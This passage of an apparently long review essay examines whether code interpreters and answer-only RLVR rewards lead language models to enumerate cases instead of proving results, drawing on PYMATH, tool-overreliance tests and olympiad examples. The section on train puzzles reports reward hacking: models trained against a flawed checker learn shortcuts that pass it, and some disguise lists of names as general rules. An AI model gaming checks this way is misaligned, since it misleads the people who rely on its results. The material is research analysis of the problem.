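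The trend with tool calls may also arise because hard problems lead a model both to call the interpreter more often and to argue less well. The judge compares two solutions to the same problem, but this only partly controls for difficulty, because the comparison is restricted to correct answers. Suppose that a model finds the key idea in half of its attempts at a hard problem, whether or not it has code. Without code, it gets the answer only when it finds the idea. With code, it can also get the answer by a long search. When both solutions are correct and the one with code used many calls, the one without code contains the idea and the other lacks it. The judge would prefer the solution without code in those cases, even though the model finds the idea equally often with code.

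The researchers could have partly tested this by reporting the trend separately for each level of difficulty. More than four fifths of PYMATH comes from a collection that rates each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10, and they used those ratings to exclude problems rated below 5.

The miss rate has a similar flaw. The study's public code and data, Megagon Labs' *TIM*, include a command that computes miss rates from one file of correct solutions at a time, so the averages with and without code seem to cover different problems. o4-mini answered 451 of the 1,000 problems correctly without code and 644 with it. The extra problems are probably harder and may have longer reference solutions, which would raise the miss rate even if o4-mini wrote the same solutions to the other problems.

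A valid proof can also lack steps in the reference solution because it uses a different method. In the six-integers problem, a solver who worked through all 45 quadratic equations would have a complete proof, but a judge comparing it with the inequality solution might still mark the bound n ≤ 6 as missing. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can penalize valid alternatives. To limit this, they prompt the judge to accept an equivalent justification for a step. Even so, correct solutions written without code missed 46% of the reference steps on average, which suggests that the measure counts many differences besides gaps in the argument.

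Step correctness is even harder to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.0% without code and GPT-5 only 57.5%, although GPT-5 answered more than twice as many problems correctly and missed fewer reference steps. The researchers say that such scorers handle long, self-correcting solutions poorly, and that they compare each model only with itself. They also tested the scorer by deleting random steps from pairs of solutions that it had rated correct. After they removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the steps, its verdicts on the two solutions agreed in 89%, 86% and 81% of cases. This suggests that deletions affect both solutions similarly, but it doesn't show that the scorer detects missing steps, which are the main symptom of myopia.

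The researchers also read some solutions themselves. For each model, they chose the ten with the highest miss rates among those that had a correct answer, lost to the version without code, and contained at least one step the scorer had flagged. Two of the researchers found myopia in 38 of these 70 solutions (54.3%). This figure doesn't measure how common myopia is in ordinary use, because the sample includes only the most suspicious solutions. They found no myopia in the other 32, even though all the automatic measures had singled them out.

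Myopia was more frequent in the solutions of Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, the two models for which the judge did not favour the version without code. For these models, the human readers' findings support the researchers' view better than the judge's verdicts do. The audit confirms that the behaviour exists but not that access to code causes it, because it included neither a random sample of solutions for comparison nor solutions that the same models wrote without tools.

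According to Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, the average gap is modest because their selection of problems is imperfect, their measures are not very sensitive, and most models gained little accuracy from code on PYMATH. All of this could be true, but a more sensitive measure might also show a smaller effect by no longer counting alternative proofs and differences in style.

### Two remedies for GPT-4.1

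If code displaces reasoning that a model could otherwise do, researchers should be able to restore the reasoning without removing the code. They tried this with GPT-4.1 in two ways. In one, they added a one-sentence instruction after each problem, worded as if the model had written it, to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and derive the solution mathematically.

The other was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make it more likely to produce the preferred one. The preferred responses were solutions that GPT-4.1 had written with the extra sentence. To make the rejected ones, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite passages that followed a block of code so that they relied on the code's output and skipped steps. Both solutions in a pair reached the correct answer, so that the training would target the argument rather than the result.

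| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Win rate | Miss rate | Step correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without code | 24.6 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 88.6 |
| With code | 27.0 | 45.6 | 49.9 | 85.9 |
| With code and the added sentence | 25.1 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 82.9 |
| With code and preference training | 27.6 | 58.2 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

The added sentence raised the win rate by 7.1 points but removed most of the accuracy gain from code. Preference training raised the win rate by 12.6 points and gave the highest accuracy of the four versions, though its lead over ordinary use of code was only six problems in 1,000. Step correctness fell with both remedies, so either they made individual steps worse or the scorer is unreliable here too.

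The higher win rate after training suggests that GPT-4.1 could already write the reasoning it had been leaving out, which supports displacement over a lack of ability. But some of the gain may be stylistic. The instructions for the rejected solutions suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", and a model can learn to avoid such phrases without proving any more than before.

GPT-4.1 may also have left out the reasoning because nobody had asked for it. The paper includes the prompts for selecting problems, judging solutions and rewriting passages, but not the one that the seven models received with each problem. The guide to the public code does not include it either, so it is unclear whether the models were told to prove their answers. Some of the problems, such as the lame king problem, ask only for a value. If the prompt did too, a model that reported a value found by search had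 done what the user asked, and the extra sentence was the first request for a derivation.

### When the interpreter returns a false number

PYMATH compares whole solutions, in which many things change at once. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) isolates the question of whether a program's output can override an answer that the model would have got right by itself. The researchers gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems, each with one operation, such as a multiplication or a logarithm. The models wrote and ran their own code, but the researchers altered the numbers it returned. If the true result was 100 and the chosen error was 20%, the model might receive 120, 83.333, or the negative of either.

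When the error was between 1% and 100%, the models gave the false number as their final answer in 35.5% of runs. When it was larger, up to a factor of about 100, they did so in 24.5%. On problems that a model had solved without the tool in at least two of three attempts, the models accepted the false number 33.5% of the time when the error was in the smaller range. GPT-5.4-nano answered 93.6% of the problems correctly without code, yet accepted the false output on 60.2% of those it could solve. At the other extreme, Muse-Glimmer-30B did so on 4.7%.

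The models were selective about which outputs they accepted. With the smaller errors, they accepted 56.3% of false numbers that had the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the wrong one. They also called the tool more often when its output was false. When two Qwen reasoning models accepted a false number, their final reasoning often mentioned a conflict (88% and 96% of runs) and contained the correct value (73% and 64%). Across all the models, only 119 of the 7,520 final answers that used a false number from the code tool included a warning.

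Whether models accept a false number seems to depend heavily on how they receive it. In a comparison of six models, they accepted the false number in 40.2% of runs when it came from the tool, but in only 1.8% when the user stated it in the prompt. Yang and colleagues caution that the two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the exchange was set up. When they told the six models to verify conflicting results with further tool use, acceptance fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, and accuracy did not fall when the tool's output was correct.

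This is more direct evidence than PYMATH offers that a tool's output can displace an answer the model could work out itself. But its bearing on proofs is limited. Accepting a wrong product is a different mistake from accepting a correct list of cases as a proof. The researchers had also instructed the models to use the tool, and for a logarithm to three decimal places, a working interpreter is more reliable than a model's own arithmetic, so trusting it is usually right. On mathematical word problems, which need more than one operation, the override rate for seven models was lower, at 21.4%. The researchers tested stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, only with web search.

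### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the PYMATH comparison on models released in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks, and in some of them code does replace reasoning. *MathConstraint* (2026) tests models on 329 combinatorial problems whose answers a program can verify. With Python, GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.9% to 80.9%, Gemini-3.1-Pro's from 51.7% to 72.9%, and Claude-4.6-Sonnet's from 18.5% to 70.5%. *MathConstraint* concludes that tools substitute for reasoning, because Claude-4.6-Sonnet reasoned at less length and, without Python, settled on objects that broke the rules. This substitution does no mathematical harm when the task is to produce an object that satisfies given constraints, since one valid object is enough.

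*DecoyCount* (2026) reports a result that looks more like PYMATH's. It sets visual counting tasks with traps and compares a model's reasoning with and without a hint that identifies the trap. A built-in computing tool raised GPT-6's accuracy without the hint from 27.3% to 35.7%, but widened the gap in reasoning between the two conditions by 2.6 points. *DecoyCount* cautions against concluding that the tool did harm, because it also made the reasoning longer and changed its structure. The same caution applies to PYMATH, where the interpreter may change the form of a solution as well as its logic.

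Running code more often does not always go with weaker arguments. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), where models write graduate-level proofs for formal verification, those that ran code more often tended to produce more proofs that passed. The correlation was modest, as GPT-5 did well with very few runs and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly with many. But these models used the feedback from each run to repair the proof itself, whereas looping over values of n does nothing to complete the argument.

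Models can also use ordinary Python to support their reasoning. In one example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out a solution in text and then used Python to confirm it. In another, access to Python led Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, to take an inefficient and incorrect approach to a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training with the tool. If they are right, whether code displaces reasoning depends on what training has taught the model to do with code, as well as on access.

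## The view that rewarding final answers selects for enumeration

Developers who train a model on olympiad problems usually have the correct answers but no easy way to grade proofs, so RLVR rewards correct answers. This alone could explain why models enumerate. If checking cases often produces the right answer, and the reward depends only on the answer, training will make models check cases more often, even when the checking doesn't prove the answer.

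*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then calculates each solution's "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It adjusts the model to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reasoning behind an answer doesn't affect the calculation, but the adjustment affects the whole solution, including its approach, and can carry over to other problems.

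### A worked example

Suppose that a model derives its answer in half of its solutions and enumerates in the other half. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Derivations reach the right answer 40% of the time and are complete proofs 30% of the time. Enumerations reach the right answer 70% of the time, but only 5% include a cutoff or another argument that makes them proofs. A typical group of 40 solutions would then look like this:

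| | Derivation | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 20 | 20 |
| Right answers | 8 | 14 |
| Complete proofs | 6 | 1 |
| Total advantage if the reward is for right answers | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Total advantage if the reward is for complete proofs | +2.5 | −2.5 |

The totals leave out the division by the standard deviation, which doesn't change their signs. With an answer-only reward, 22 of the 40 solutions earn 1, so the average is 0.55. Each accepted solution has an advantage of 0.45 and each rejected one −0.55, so the enumerations total 14 × 0.45 − 6 × 0.55 = 3.0. With a proof-graded reward, the average is 7/40 = 0.175, so the derivations total 6 × 0.825 − 14 × 0.175 = 2.5.

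Suppose that after each round the model uses each approach in proportion to the number of accepted solutions that approach produced. Under the answer-only reward, the ratio of enumerations to derivations grows by a factor of 70/40 = 1.75 per round. After five rounds, 94% of solutions are enumerations, the share of right answers has risen from 55% to 68%, and the share of complete proofs has fallen from 17.5% to 6.4%. Under the proof-graded reward, the ratio of derivations to enumerations grows sixfold per round, and after two rounds 97% of solutions are derivations. Complete proofs have risen to 29%, but right answers have fallen to 41%, so a developer who looked only at answers would think the training had failed.

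Real training takes smaller steps and also improves the model's skill at each approach. The direction depends on which approach finds more right answers to begin with, and a code interpreter can tip the balance, since it makes long searches cheap. (With one, o4-mini answered many more PYMATH problems correctly.)

An answer-only reward also doesn't favor complete enumerations over incomplete ones. In the example, the one enumeration with a cutoff earns the same 0.45 as the 13 correct ones without it. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which the solutions were nearly complete. The problem asks for the last digit of the sum of row 2,023 in a triangle of numbers. Every row starts and ends with 1, and every other entry is one more than the sum of the two above it. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet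 4 found by enumeration that a quantity in their solutions had the same value at 21 as at 1, and declared it periodic without proof.

A proof of the row sum's last digit takes only a few lines. If Sₙ is the sum of row n, then Sₙ = 2Sₙ₋₁ + n − 2, so the last digits of Sₙ₋₁ and n determine the last digit of Sₙ. Rows 1 and 21 have sums with the same last digit, and their row numbers also end in the same digit, so the last digits of the sums repeat every 20 rows. The sum of row 2,023 therefore has the same last digit as the sum of row 3, which is 5. A checker that compares answers would accept 5 with or without this proof.

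### Whether rewarding answers also rewards sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding only final answers favours correct reasoning. Their theorem assumes that a correct chain of thought reaches the right answer with probability α, and an incorrect or incomplete one with a lower probability β. If p is the share of correct chains and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average advantage is positive for correct chains, at (1 − p)(α − β)/σ, and negative for the others, at −p(α − β)/σ. They conclude that correct chains become steadily more common.

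The worked example meets the theorem's assumption, yet proofs become rarer in it. All 7 proofs have the right answer, so α = 1, while 15 of the other 33 solutions do, so β is about 0.45. The proofs have a higher average advantage than the rest, as the theorem requires. But the model in the example can only choose whether to derive or enumerate, not whether a derivation will be a correct proof. Since most accepted solutions are enumerations, it learns to enumerate. The theorem's conclusion holds if training on a correct chain mainly teaches the model to reason correctly, but it can fail if training mainly teaches the model which approach to take.

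Experiments so far mostly support Wen and colleagues on the general trend. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR with its untrained base, counting a solution only if a smaller model judged its reasoning correct as well as its answer. The trained model did better however many attempts they allowed, up to 1,024. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with answer-only rewards on 8,967 problems, and its score on the advanced part of a proof benchmark rose from 14.8% to 25.2%. Later training on graded proofs raised the score to 38.1%. This model had first learned to imitate carefully argued solutions, so derivation may already have worked better for it than enumeration.

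But many rewarded solutions are unsound. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 26.28% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had flawed reasoning, as judged by Claude. Mang and colleagues had four annotators classify the flaws in solutions that reached the correct answer, written by a four-billion-parameter model rewarded only for its final answers. Of the 131 flaws in their table, 21 were "inductive overgeneralization", where the model tests a few cases and asserts a general rule. In one example, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation for every positive integer n. It tried f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, checked only n = 1, and declared this pair the only solution, which is correct.

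They then trained the same base model with a different reward. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a small model scored each solution against it from 0 to 10. The schemes required enough evidence for a general proof, not just consistency with a few examples. With this reward, the model produced at least one solution with both the right answer and sound reasoning in 1,024 attempts on 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% with the answer-only reward. "Miracle steps", where the correct result appears suddenly after invalid reasoning, fell from 175 to 50.

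This supports the view that the reward affects how models argue, but it provides little evidence about enumeration. Mang and colleagues don't mention overgeneralisation among the large reductions, and minor errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Gemini-2.5-Pro judged the final solutions, and it had also written the marking schemes and scored the examples used to train the reward model. When the researchers checked for favouritism, Gemini agreed with human annotators about 88% of the time for both models.

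### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

The most direct evidence that a reward can teach a model to enumerate comes from logic puzzles. Helff and colleagues gave models 1,000 puzzles about toy trains. Each one describes several trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual checker tests whether the rule gives the right labels for the trains in the puzzle. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

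The researchers detect such lists by also checking each output on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but the same colour and other attributes. If train0 becomes t1, a rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list that includes train0 fails. An output that passes the original check and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test uses only the final output, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

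The table shows some of the results. The puzzles have 20 levels of difficulty, and accuracy is the share of puzzles solved with a rule that still works after renaming.

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Accuracy on the five hardest levels | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 32 |
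| GPT-5-mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | Presumably not | 2% | 0 |

(The paper's text gives 84 for GPT-5-mini at high effort, but its detailed table adds up to 83.)

None of the models trained without RLVR took a shortcut. The others took more shortcuts as difficulty increased, 40 on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano took nearly three quarters of them, but the pattern remains without it. On the five hardest levels, the original checker would have accepted about 77% of GPT-5-nano's outputs and only 50% of GPT-5's, although GPT-5 found far more real rules.

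GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts the longer it reasoned, from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The researchers suggest that models may use the extra computation to find weaknesses in the checker. But accuracy on the hardest puzzles also rose from 8% to 44%, so a good deal of the extra effort went into finding real rules.

GPT-5-mini openly listed trains by name, but some lists were disguised as rules. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or one of several other named cars. This looks like a general rule because it applies to any train, but each named car belongs to only one train. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged hiding the shortcut. The answer may also have taken this form simply because the puzzle required a rule.

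The comparison between models cannot show that RLVR causes shortcuts. Two of the three OLMo models took no shortcuts, although they are known to have had RLVR, and the researchers could only presume how OpenAI trained its models. They therefore ran a controlled experiment, training two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each. The only difference was that the original checker determined one copy's reward and the check with renamed objects determined the other's.

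When the original check was the reward, the model's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original check then kept rising while its score on the renamed one levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. When the renamed check was the reward, the gap stayed near zero. Everything else was the same, so the choice of check probably caused the gap, although a single run of each kind doesn't show how much its size would vary.

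A flawed checker does not always have this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write programs, using either a few original tests per task or about a hundred extra ones. In the main model, nearly half of the rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones were genuinely wrong. But such programs did not become more common over 400 training steps, and the two versions of the model ended up almost equally good on new tasks. The models had made the same mistakes before training. The results may differ because a wrong program usually helps with only one task, whereas listing works on every train puzzle. Enumeration is more like listing, because the same loop can solve many olympiad problems.

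### What an experiment on olympiad proofs would need

Helff and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to mathematics, and the analogy with trains has limits. A list of eastbound trains is wrong when the task asks for a rule, so a better checker can reject it. But if an olympiad problem asks only for a number, a bounded search that finds it is correct, and even a better comparison of answers won't reveal that the proof is missing. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) come somewhat closer to mathematics. They trained models on two combinatorial problems, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence, though neither calls for a proof. They found that RLVR often improved scores by reinforcing superficial heuristics.

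An experiment to test this view would train copies of one model on the same olympiad problems, all with final answers and proofs that graders could mark. Every copy would have the same code interpreter and number of training steps. Some would earn rewards for right answers and others for complete proofs, with several runs of each. Graders who didn't know which copy had written a solution would then count how often solutions to new problems relied on a search without a cutoff. They would make the same count for the original model, to separate habits that the reward created from those the model already had. Half of the test prompts should explicitly ask for a proof, because a model that gives only a number when asked for one may still be able to prove its answer.

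No published experiment appears to meet these conditions. Mang and colleagues come closest because they changed only the reward, but their models had no interpreter and they did not count searches separately. Li and colleagues used both kinds of reward in sequence on one model, so later gains could come from the extra training as well as the change of reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares rewards for steps and for answers, but on a model with only half a billion parameters, using single runs and 45 test problems.

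### How benchmark designers guard against search and guessing

Benchmarks that mark only answers have the same weakness as answer-only rewards. Balunovic and colleagues warned about brute force and added proof contests to MathArena in response. In 2025, the best models averaged about 90% on four final-answer contests but scored below 40% on that year's IMO. Newer models are much better at proofs. Li and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at 80.7% on IMO-ProofBench, another set of proof problems. MathArena also has a separate category for problems that often require code. These problems come from the programming website Project Euler, and models can run up to 20 programs on each.

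*Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) presents OlymMATH, a benchmark of 350 olympiad-level problems, and describes how models guess. On one optimisation problem, OpenAI's o3-mini assumed that two sides were equal because the problem was symmetric, without proving that this gave the best value. Such guesses are often right, but they can fail. For example, if a and b are non-negative and add up to 2, then a² + b² is smallest when they are equal, but largest when one of them is 0. On a harder OlymMATH problem, a model that assumed symmetry answered 3081 instead of the correct answer, 2625.

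Sun and colleagues chose problems on which they expected such guesses to fail. When a problem has several solutions, they ask for a single number that combines them all, such as their sum, so a model that misses one gets no credit. But a model can still get credit for a complete list without proving that it is complete. In the six-integers problem, the starting values 1, 2 and 6 add up to 9, and a script that stopped at n = 100 would give that total without proving that no larger value works. OlymMATH also has 150 problems that require a proof in Lean, but these are separate from the 200 problems with numerical answers, so they can't be used to tell which of those answers were guesses. Sun and colleagues say they did not measure what share were.

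Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues designed an earlier benchmark, *MATHCONSTRUCT* (February 2025), to counter brute force. It contains 126 competition problems that ask for an object, such as a matrix or a colouring, which a program can verify. They generally avoided problems with a single integer answer and preferred those with too many possible objects for a lucky guess. They also changed the numbers in each problem to create 475 versions in all, and reported how often a model solved every version of a problem. Like renaming the trains, this favours a general method over a result that works only once. o3-mini, the best model they tested, had an average accuracy of 53.8% but solved every version of only 34.9% of the problems.

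During development, Balunović and colleagues had a code-writing agent try to solve the problems by brute force, and they revised or removed those it solved too easily. On the final set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8.1% when told to use only brute force. It solved 16.7% when encouraged to search small cases and generalise from them, compared with 15.3% with ordinary use of code. The researchers kept the problems that could be solved by generalising from small cases because they regard finding a pattern as meaningful reasoning.

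That is a fair choice for a benchmark of constructions, but it leaves out the part of a maximum problem that a bounded search cannot settle. One problem in the benchmark states that the highest possible score for a colouring is 7 and asks only for a colouring that achieves it, so a model never has to prove that a score of 8 is impossible.

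## The view that enumeration is a reasonable use of computation

MATHCONSTRUCT counts finding a pattern in small cases as good reasoning, and mathematicians have worked this way for centuries. Buzzard (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, gives the example of two human calculators, Felkel and Vega, who published factor tables for the whole numbers up to 408,000 in 1776 and 1777. Adrien-Marie Legendre used tables like these to guess a formula for roughly how many primes lie below N. Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin proved what is now called the prime number theorem about a century later. More counting would never have proved it, but without the counting Legendre would have had little basis for his guess. On the favourable view, a model that runs a script before it has an argument is, like Legendre, using computed cases to form a conjecture.

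### What a loop saves

Lin and Xu make the most formal case for giving models a code interpreter, in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. Their first theorem is about the set of responses that a model produces with at least some small probability. The interpreter removes nothing from this set, because the model can ignore the tool. To show that a tool can add to the set, Lin and Xu imagine a black box that returns a random but fixed string of m bits for each input. A model that can query the box always gets the right string, while one without access has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a million for m = 20.

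Olympiad problems don't contain such boxes, so the second theorem matters more here. It compares writing an algorithm as code with working through it in text, given a fixed budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A loop that checks every number up to N takes a few dozen tokens to write, whether N is a hundred or ten million. A model working in text has to write out each check separately. At ten tokens per case, ten million cases would take 100 million tokens. For any budget, some problems have too many cases to check in text, even though the code to check them would fit.

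The theorem only partly defends enumeration, because it compares two versions of the same algorithm. It shows that code is the more efficient way to check ten million cases, but not that checking them was a good plan. In the six-integers problem, a single inequality covers every n above 6, which no loop over n can do.

Lin and Xu also tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 512 of the hardest problems in an olympiad collection. With 256 attempts at each problem, the version with code solved 82.0% of the problems at least once, and the text-only version solved 68.4%. The version with code was about 9 points ahead even on the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated least suited to a standard algorithm. However, all 512 problems have answers that a program can check, so a lucky guess counted as a success. The charts also label only the version with code as trained by reinforcement learning, so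 the training may explain part of the gap.

In a further experiment, Lin and Xu gave correct solutions an extra reward during training if they ran code early. The model's first code call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

### Three patterns of code use

Lin and Xu found three recurring patterns in how the model used code. Sometimes it had a method for reaching the answer and used code for a long calculation. Sometimes it reasoned first and turned the problem into one that a program could search. Sometimes it tested guesses with short scripts before settling on an argument.

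Their example of the last pattern asks for the largest λ such that, for all positive p, q, r and s, the equation

(pz³ + 2qz² + 2rz + s)(qz³ + 2pz² + 2sz + r) = 0

has a solution z = a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model set all four letters to 1 and found that the largest ratio |b|/|a| was √3, so λ cannot be greater than √3. It then had Python compute the roots of the first factor for a few other choices. Each time the largest ratio was well above √3, and the model turned to algebra to prove that √3 always works.

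Lin and Xu present this as a move from exploration to rigorous proof, but the proof is wrong. The model correctly derived pa²(3 − λ²) + 4qa + 2r = 0 for a non-real root of the first factor with ratio λ. It then argued that 3 − λ² must be negative because the other terms are positive. But 4qa is negative whenever a is negative, and a was −1/2 in the model's first example. Its conclusion that every non-real root has a ratio above √3 is false. With p = 1, q = 3/2 and r = s = 2, the first factor is z³ + 3z² + 4z + 2, whose roots include −1 ± i, with a ratio of 1.

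A valid proof has to use both factors. In the first, the product of the two middle coefficients is 4qr/ps times the product of the outer two. In the second, it is 4ps/qr times that product. These multiples have a product of 16, so one of them is at most 4. A short calculation shows that a cubic with positive coefficients and a multiple of at most 4 has a non-real root with a ratio of at least √3. So the exploration led to the right number, and one more well-chosen run would have shown that the proof was false.

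The example of turning a problem into a search also has a gap. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The problem asks how many pairs (m, n) are possible with m and n up to 100. The model wrote an equation for the angles at the centre and used a program to search all 10,000 pairs for solutions. The program printed 940, which the model gave as its answer.

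But the equation assumes that the centre of the circle lies inside the polygon. A triangle with sides 1, 1 and about 1.9715 fits in a circle of radius about 2.9715, with the centre outside the triangle. This triangle meets the conditions as stated, but the search misses it. The search misses ten pairs in all, counting both orders, each with one long side and two to six short ones. In both examples the code followed the model's instructions, and the mistake was in the deduction around it.

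### Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six IMO problems in July 2025. Both worked without tools or internet access, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The sixth problem, which both missed, is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025×2025 grid except for exactly one cell in each row and each column.

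A 4×4 grid shows what a solution involves. In the table below, five tiles (A to E) cover everything except the four holes.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **A** | hole | **B** | B |
| Row 2 | A | **E** | E | hole |
| Row 3 | hole | E | E | **C** |
| Row 4 | **D** | D | hole | C |

With the holes in these places, four tiles are not enough. Any rectangle that contains two of the bold cells also contains a hole, so each bold cell needs its own tile. A full solution to the olympiad problem needs a tiling and a proof that no placement of the holes allows fewer tiles.

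*Vibe Reasoning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person at Microsoft Research guided two models to a solution. GPT-5 first claimed that an n×n grid needs 2n − 2 tiles, which gives 4,048 for n = 2025. The person told it to check its code and enumerate small cases. An exhaustive search found that five tiles are enough for n = 4, where the formula gives six.

This is a strong argument for enumeration, because written deduction does not always prevent the same mistake. Li and colleagues include a model's full solution to this problem, which gives a construction and a supposed lower bound and arrives at 2n − 2. The 4×4 tiling above refutes this answer.

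But the same search shows the danger of trusting a pattern. It gave minimums of 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11 tiles for n = 2 to 8, and GPT-5 proposed the formula (3n − 1)/2, rounded down. The formula fits all seven values but gives 13 tiles for a 9×9 grid, which needs only 12. For n = 2025 it gives 3,037.

The person then pointed out that 2025 = 45² and suggested looking only at square values of n. GPT-5 found tilings with 5, 12, 21 and 32 tiles for n = 4, 9, 16 and 25, identified a regular arrangement of the holes, and fitted the formula k² + 2k − 3 for n = k². With k = 45, this gives 2,112, the correct answer. Exhaustive search is infeasible from n = 16, so the tilings for n = 16 and 25 presumably show that 21 and 32 tiles are enough but don't rule out using fewer.

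GPT-5 failed to prove that 2,112 is the minimum, and code helped by rejecting its attempts. The person then gave the formula to Gemini 3 Pro, which looked for a set of cells like the bold ones above, no two of which can share a tile. The columns of the holes, listed row by row, form a sequence of n different numbers. By a theorem of Paul Erdős and George Szekeres, the lengths of its longest increasing and longest decreasing subsequences have a product of at least n. The sum of the two lengths is therefore at least 2√n, which explains the square root in the bound.

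Gemini tested its method for choosing the cells on 100 random arrangements of the holes in a 10×10 grid. The method worked for 98% of them, and Gemini wrote that the bound was "established". A lower bound has to hold for every arrangement, so the 2% of failures show that the method or the code still had an error. The result depends on the proof by cases that Gemini wrote afterwards. Wu and colleagues say its construction matches a published human solution.

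They say the human prompts were generic, such as "verify with code", and that the person supplied no mathematical content. But according to their appendix, the person seems to have told Gemini directly to use this kind of set, and also suggested the increasing and decreasing subsequences. Computation refuted the first formula and provided the data for the right one, while a human prompt directed the search to square grids. The proof came from deduction, with substantial human help.

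*STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from the same group that works without the human. One copy of GPT-5.5 works on the problem, a second checks each step, and a third supervises and can turn off code execution when a search isn't making progress. The system spent more than eight hours on the tiling problem. At one stage it tried to prove that at least 2,700 tiles are necessary, and it stopped only when it found a tiling with 2,112. A script confirmed that these tiles cover all 4,098,600 cells outside the holes without overlapping, which shows that 2,112 tiles are enough for the full grid. To show that fewer are not enough, the system wrote a general argument that covers every placement of the holes.

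*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeatedly varying and selecting them, also found an optimal arrangement of tiles. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system was built mainly to construct mathematical objects. The arrangement is only half of a solution. In June 2026, *ComBench* (2026) still listed the problem as unsolved by every model it evaluated, including GPT-5.5, which was tested without such a system.

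### Eleven attempts at a research problem

Some evidence suggests that models reason better when they write more code. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* (Naskręcki) compares eleven attempts by one unnamed model at a problem from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of research-level mathematics. The problem comes from arithmetic geometry, not an olympiad, and asks for one large integer. Each attempt could earn one point for each of the seven steps in the official solution. Only one attempt reached the right answer.

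Naskręcki reports that attempts that spent at least 30% of their tokens on developing an algorithm averaged 3.4 points out of 7, while those that spent none averaged 0.6. The first group has six attempts, but its average leaves out the successful one, which would raise it to 4.0. The second group has four attempts, and one other attempt, which scored 2.5, belongs to neither group. Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code, and the scores don't match the analysis's own table of completed steps. Adding up that table gives averages of about 4.7 and 1.1, so the gap stays much the same.

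Eleven attempts at a single problem cannot show that writing code caused the higher scores. Naskręcki suggests that writing code forces a model to think more rigorously about structure, but it is at least as likely that a model had an algorithm worth writing only when it had already worked out the structure. All eleven attempts had access to code and began with brute-force experiments on small values. The strong attempts used code to apply a theory of the problem. Three of the weakest extrapolated from the small cases, overestimated the answer by 6.4% to 6.8%, and scored 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

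### Unsound searches and unexplained results

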